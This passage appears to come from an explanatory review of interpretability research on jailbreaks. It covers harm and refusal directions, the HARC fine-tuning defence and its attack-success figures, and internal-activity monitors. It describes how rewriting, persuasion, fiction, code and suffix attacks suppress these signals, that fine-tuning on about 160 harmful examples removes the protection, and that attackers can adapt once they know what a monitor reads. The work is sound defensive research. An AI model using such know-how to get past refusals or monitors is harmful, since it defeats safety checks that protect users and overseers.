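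*HARC* says the signals during the response show that the model detects that it is producing harmful content, but too late to change course. The measurements support a weaker claim, because harmful and harmless responses also differ in subject, and a direction that separates them would respond to most text on a dangerous subject. The researchers also took the reading for each attack at the token where the signals peaked, so a brief disclaimer could look like a sustained tendency to refuse.

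They didn't test whether timing is why these signals fail to produce a refusal. Haiku's behaviour shows that a model can stop partway through a harmful response. Whether it does may depend on the strength of the late signal and what competes with it, as well as its timing.

### Training the signals to appear together

The *HARC* fine-tuning method builds on these findings. If an attack usually leaves either the harm signal or the refusal signal intact at some point, a model that always activates both together should be harder to jailbreak. The method adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalises it when either signal is too weak on a harmful request:

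penalty = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *r*)

Here *h* and *r* are the cosine similarities between the model's activity and the harm and refusal directions, and *m* is the target level. On a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, *h*) + max(0, *r*), which discourages both signals. The same rules apply to the response. The model also trains on examples of refusals, and another penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

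Each term in the formula depends on only one signal, so the model could reduce one penalty without changing the other. The researchers say the two signals become coupled indirectly during training. They found that the harm and refusal directions were more similar after training, both in the layers they had trained and in later ones.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

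| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The small improvement against the code attack fits the researchers' account well, because that attack leaves little of either signal in the prompt for training to amplify. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the improvement was much larger, with the attack's success rate falling from 68.8% to 24.2%.

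Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples was less effective than *HARC* and made the models refuse more harmless requests. In Llama, attacks still succeeded 15.7% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for *HARC*. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama refused 23.9%, compared with 3.5% for *HARC* and 10.9% for the original model. Part of *HARC*'s advantage may come from its penalty for changing harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

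Training only the prompt signals or only the response signals reduced average attack success about as much as training both. The main benefit of training both was fewer wrongful refusals. So the method's success doesn't show that catching harm during the response is essential, although the two partial versions differed in which attacks they handled best.

Anyone who can modify the model can easily remove the protection. In the researchers' own test, training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it. They didn't test attackers who know how the method works and design prompts to avoid both signals.

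### How the accounts fit together

Some attacks lower the harmfulness signal itself. According to Swain and Dutta, a 2024 study of jailbreaks by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that successful attacks reduced a prompt's projection onto a harmfulness direction. *HARC* found the same for rewriting in Llama, but not for the persona attack. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who first separated the harmfulness and refusal signals, also found jailbreaks that weakened refusal but left harmfulness encoded.

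Adversarial suffixes seem to suppress refusal without stopping the model from recognizing harm. Arditi and colleagues saw a sharp fall in the refusal direction under such suffixes, and they contrast this with an earlier study that found little change in the representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be true if the suffix interrupts the step from recognizing harm to refusing. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models and suffixes.

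Yin and colleagues measured what they call robust harmful features along a refusal direction, which may mix harmfulness with the decision to refuse, so their results can't settle whether the harm signal survives. Arditi and colleagues warn that their own refusal direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Pooling attacks can also mislead, because if one method lowers the harm signal and another leaves it unchanged, the average will show a partial reduction that neither method causes.

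All three of the 2026 studies examine rewriting attacks, but they describe the effects differently. Swain and Dutta report inhibited safety features, *HARC* reports a missing harm signal, and Yin and colleagues include rewriting among the attacks that silence early heads. These could be stages of one process, separate effects, or effects that differ between models. If they are stages, silencing early heads might weaken the harm signal and, in turn, the later safety features that depend on it. None of the studies took all three measurements in one model under the same attack, and only Swain and Dutta tried to restore refusal by reversing the change they had found.

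A monitor's chances depend on which of these failures occurs, and attackers can change their prompts once they know what it reads.

Anthropic already uses monitors that read a model's internal activity, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model itself rather than attacks by users. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these monitors are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The monitors Anthropic runs in production build on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
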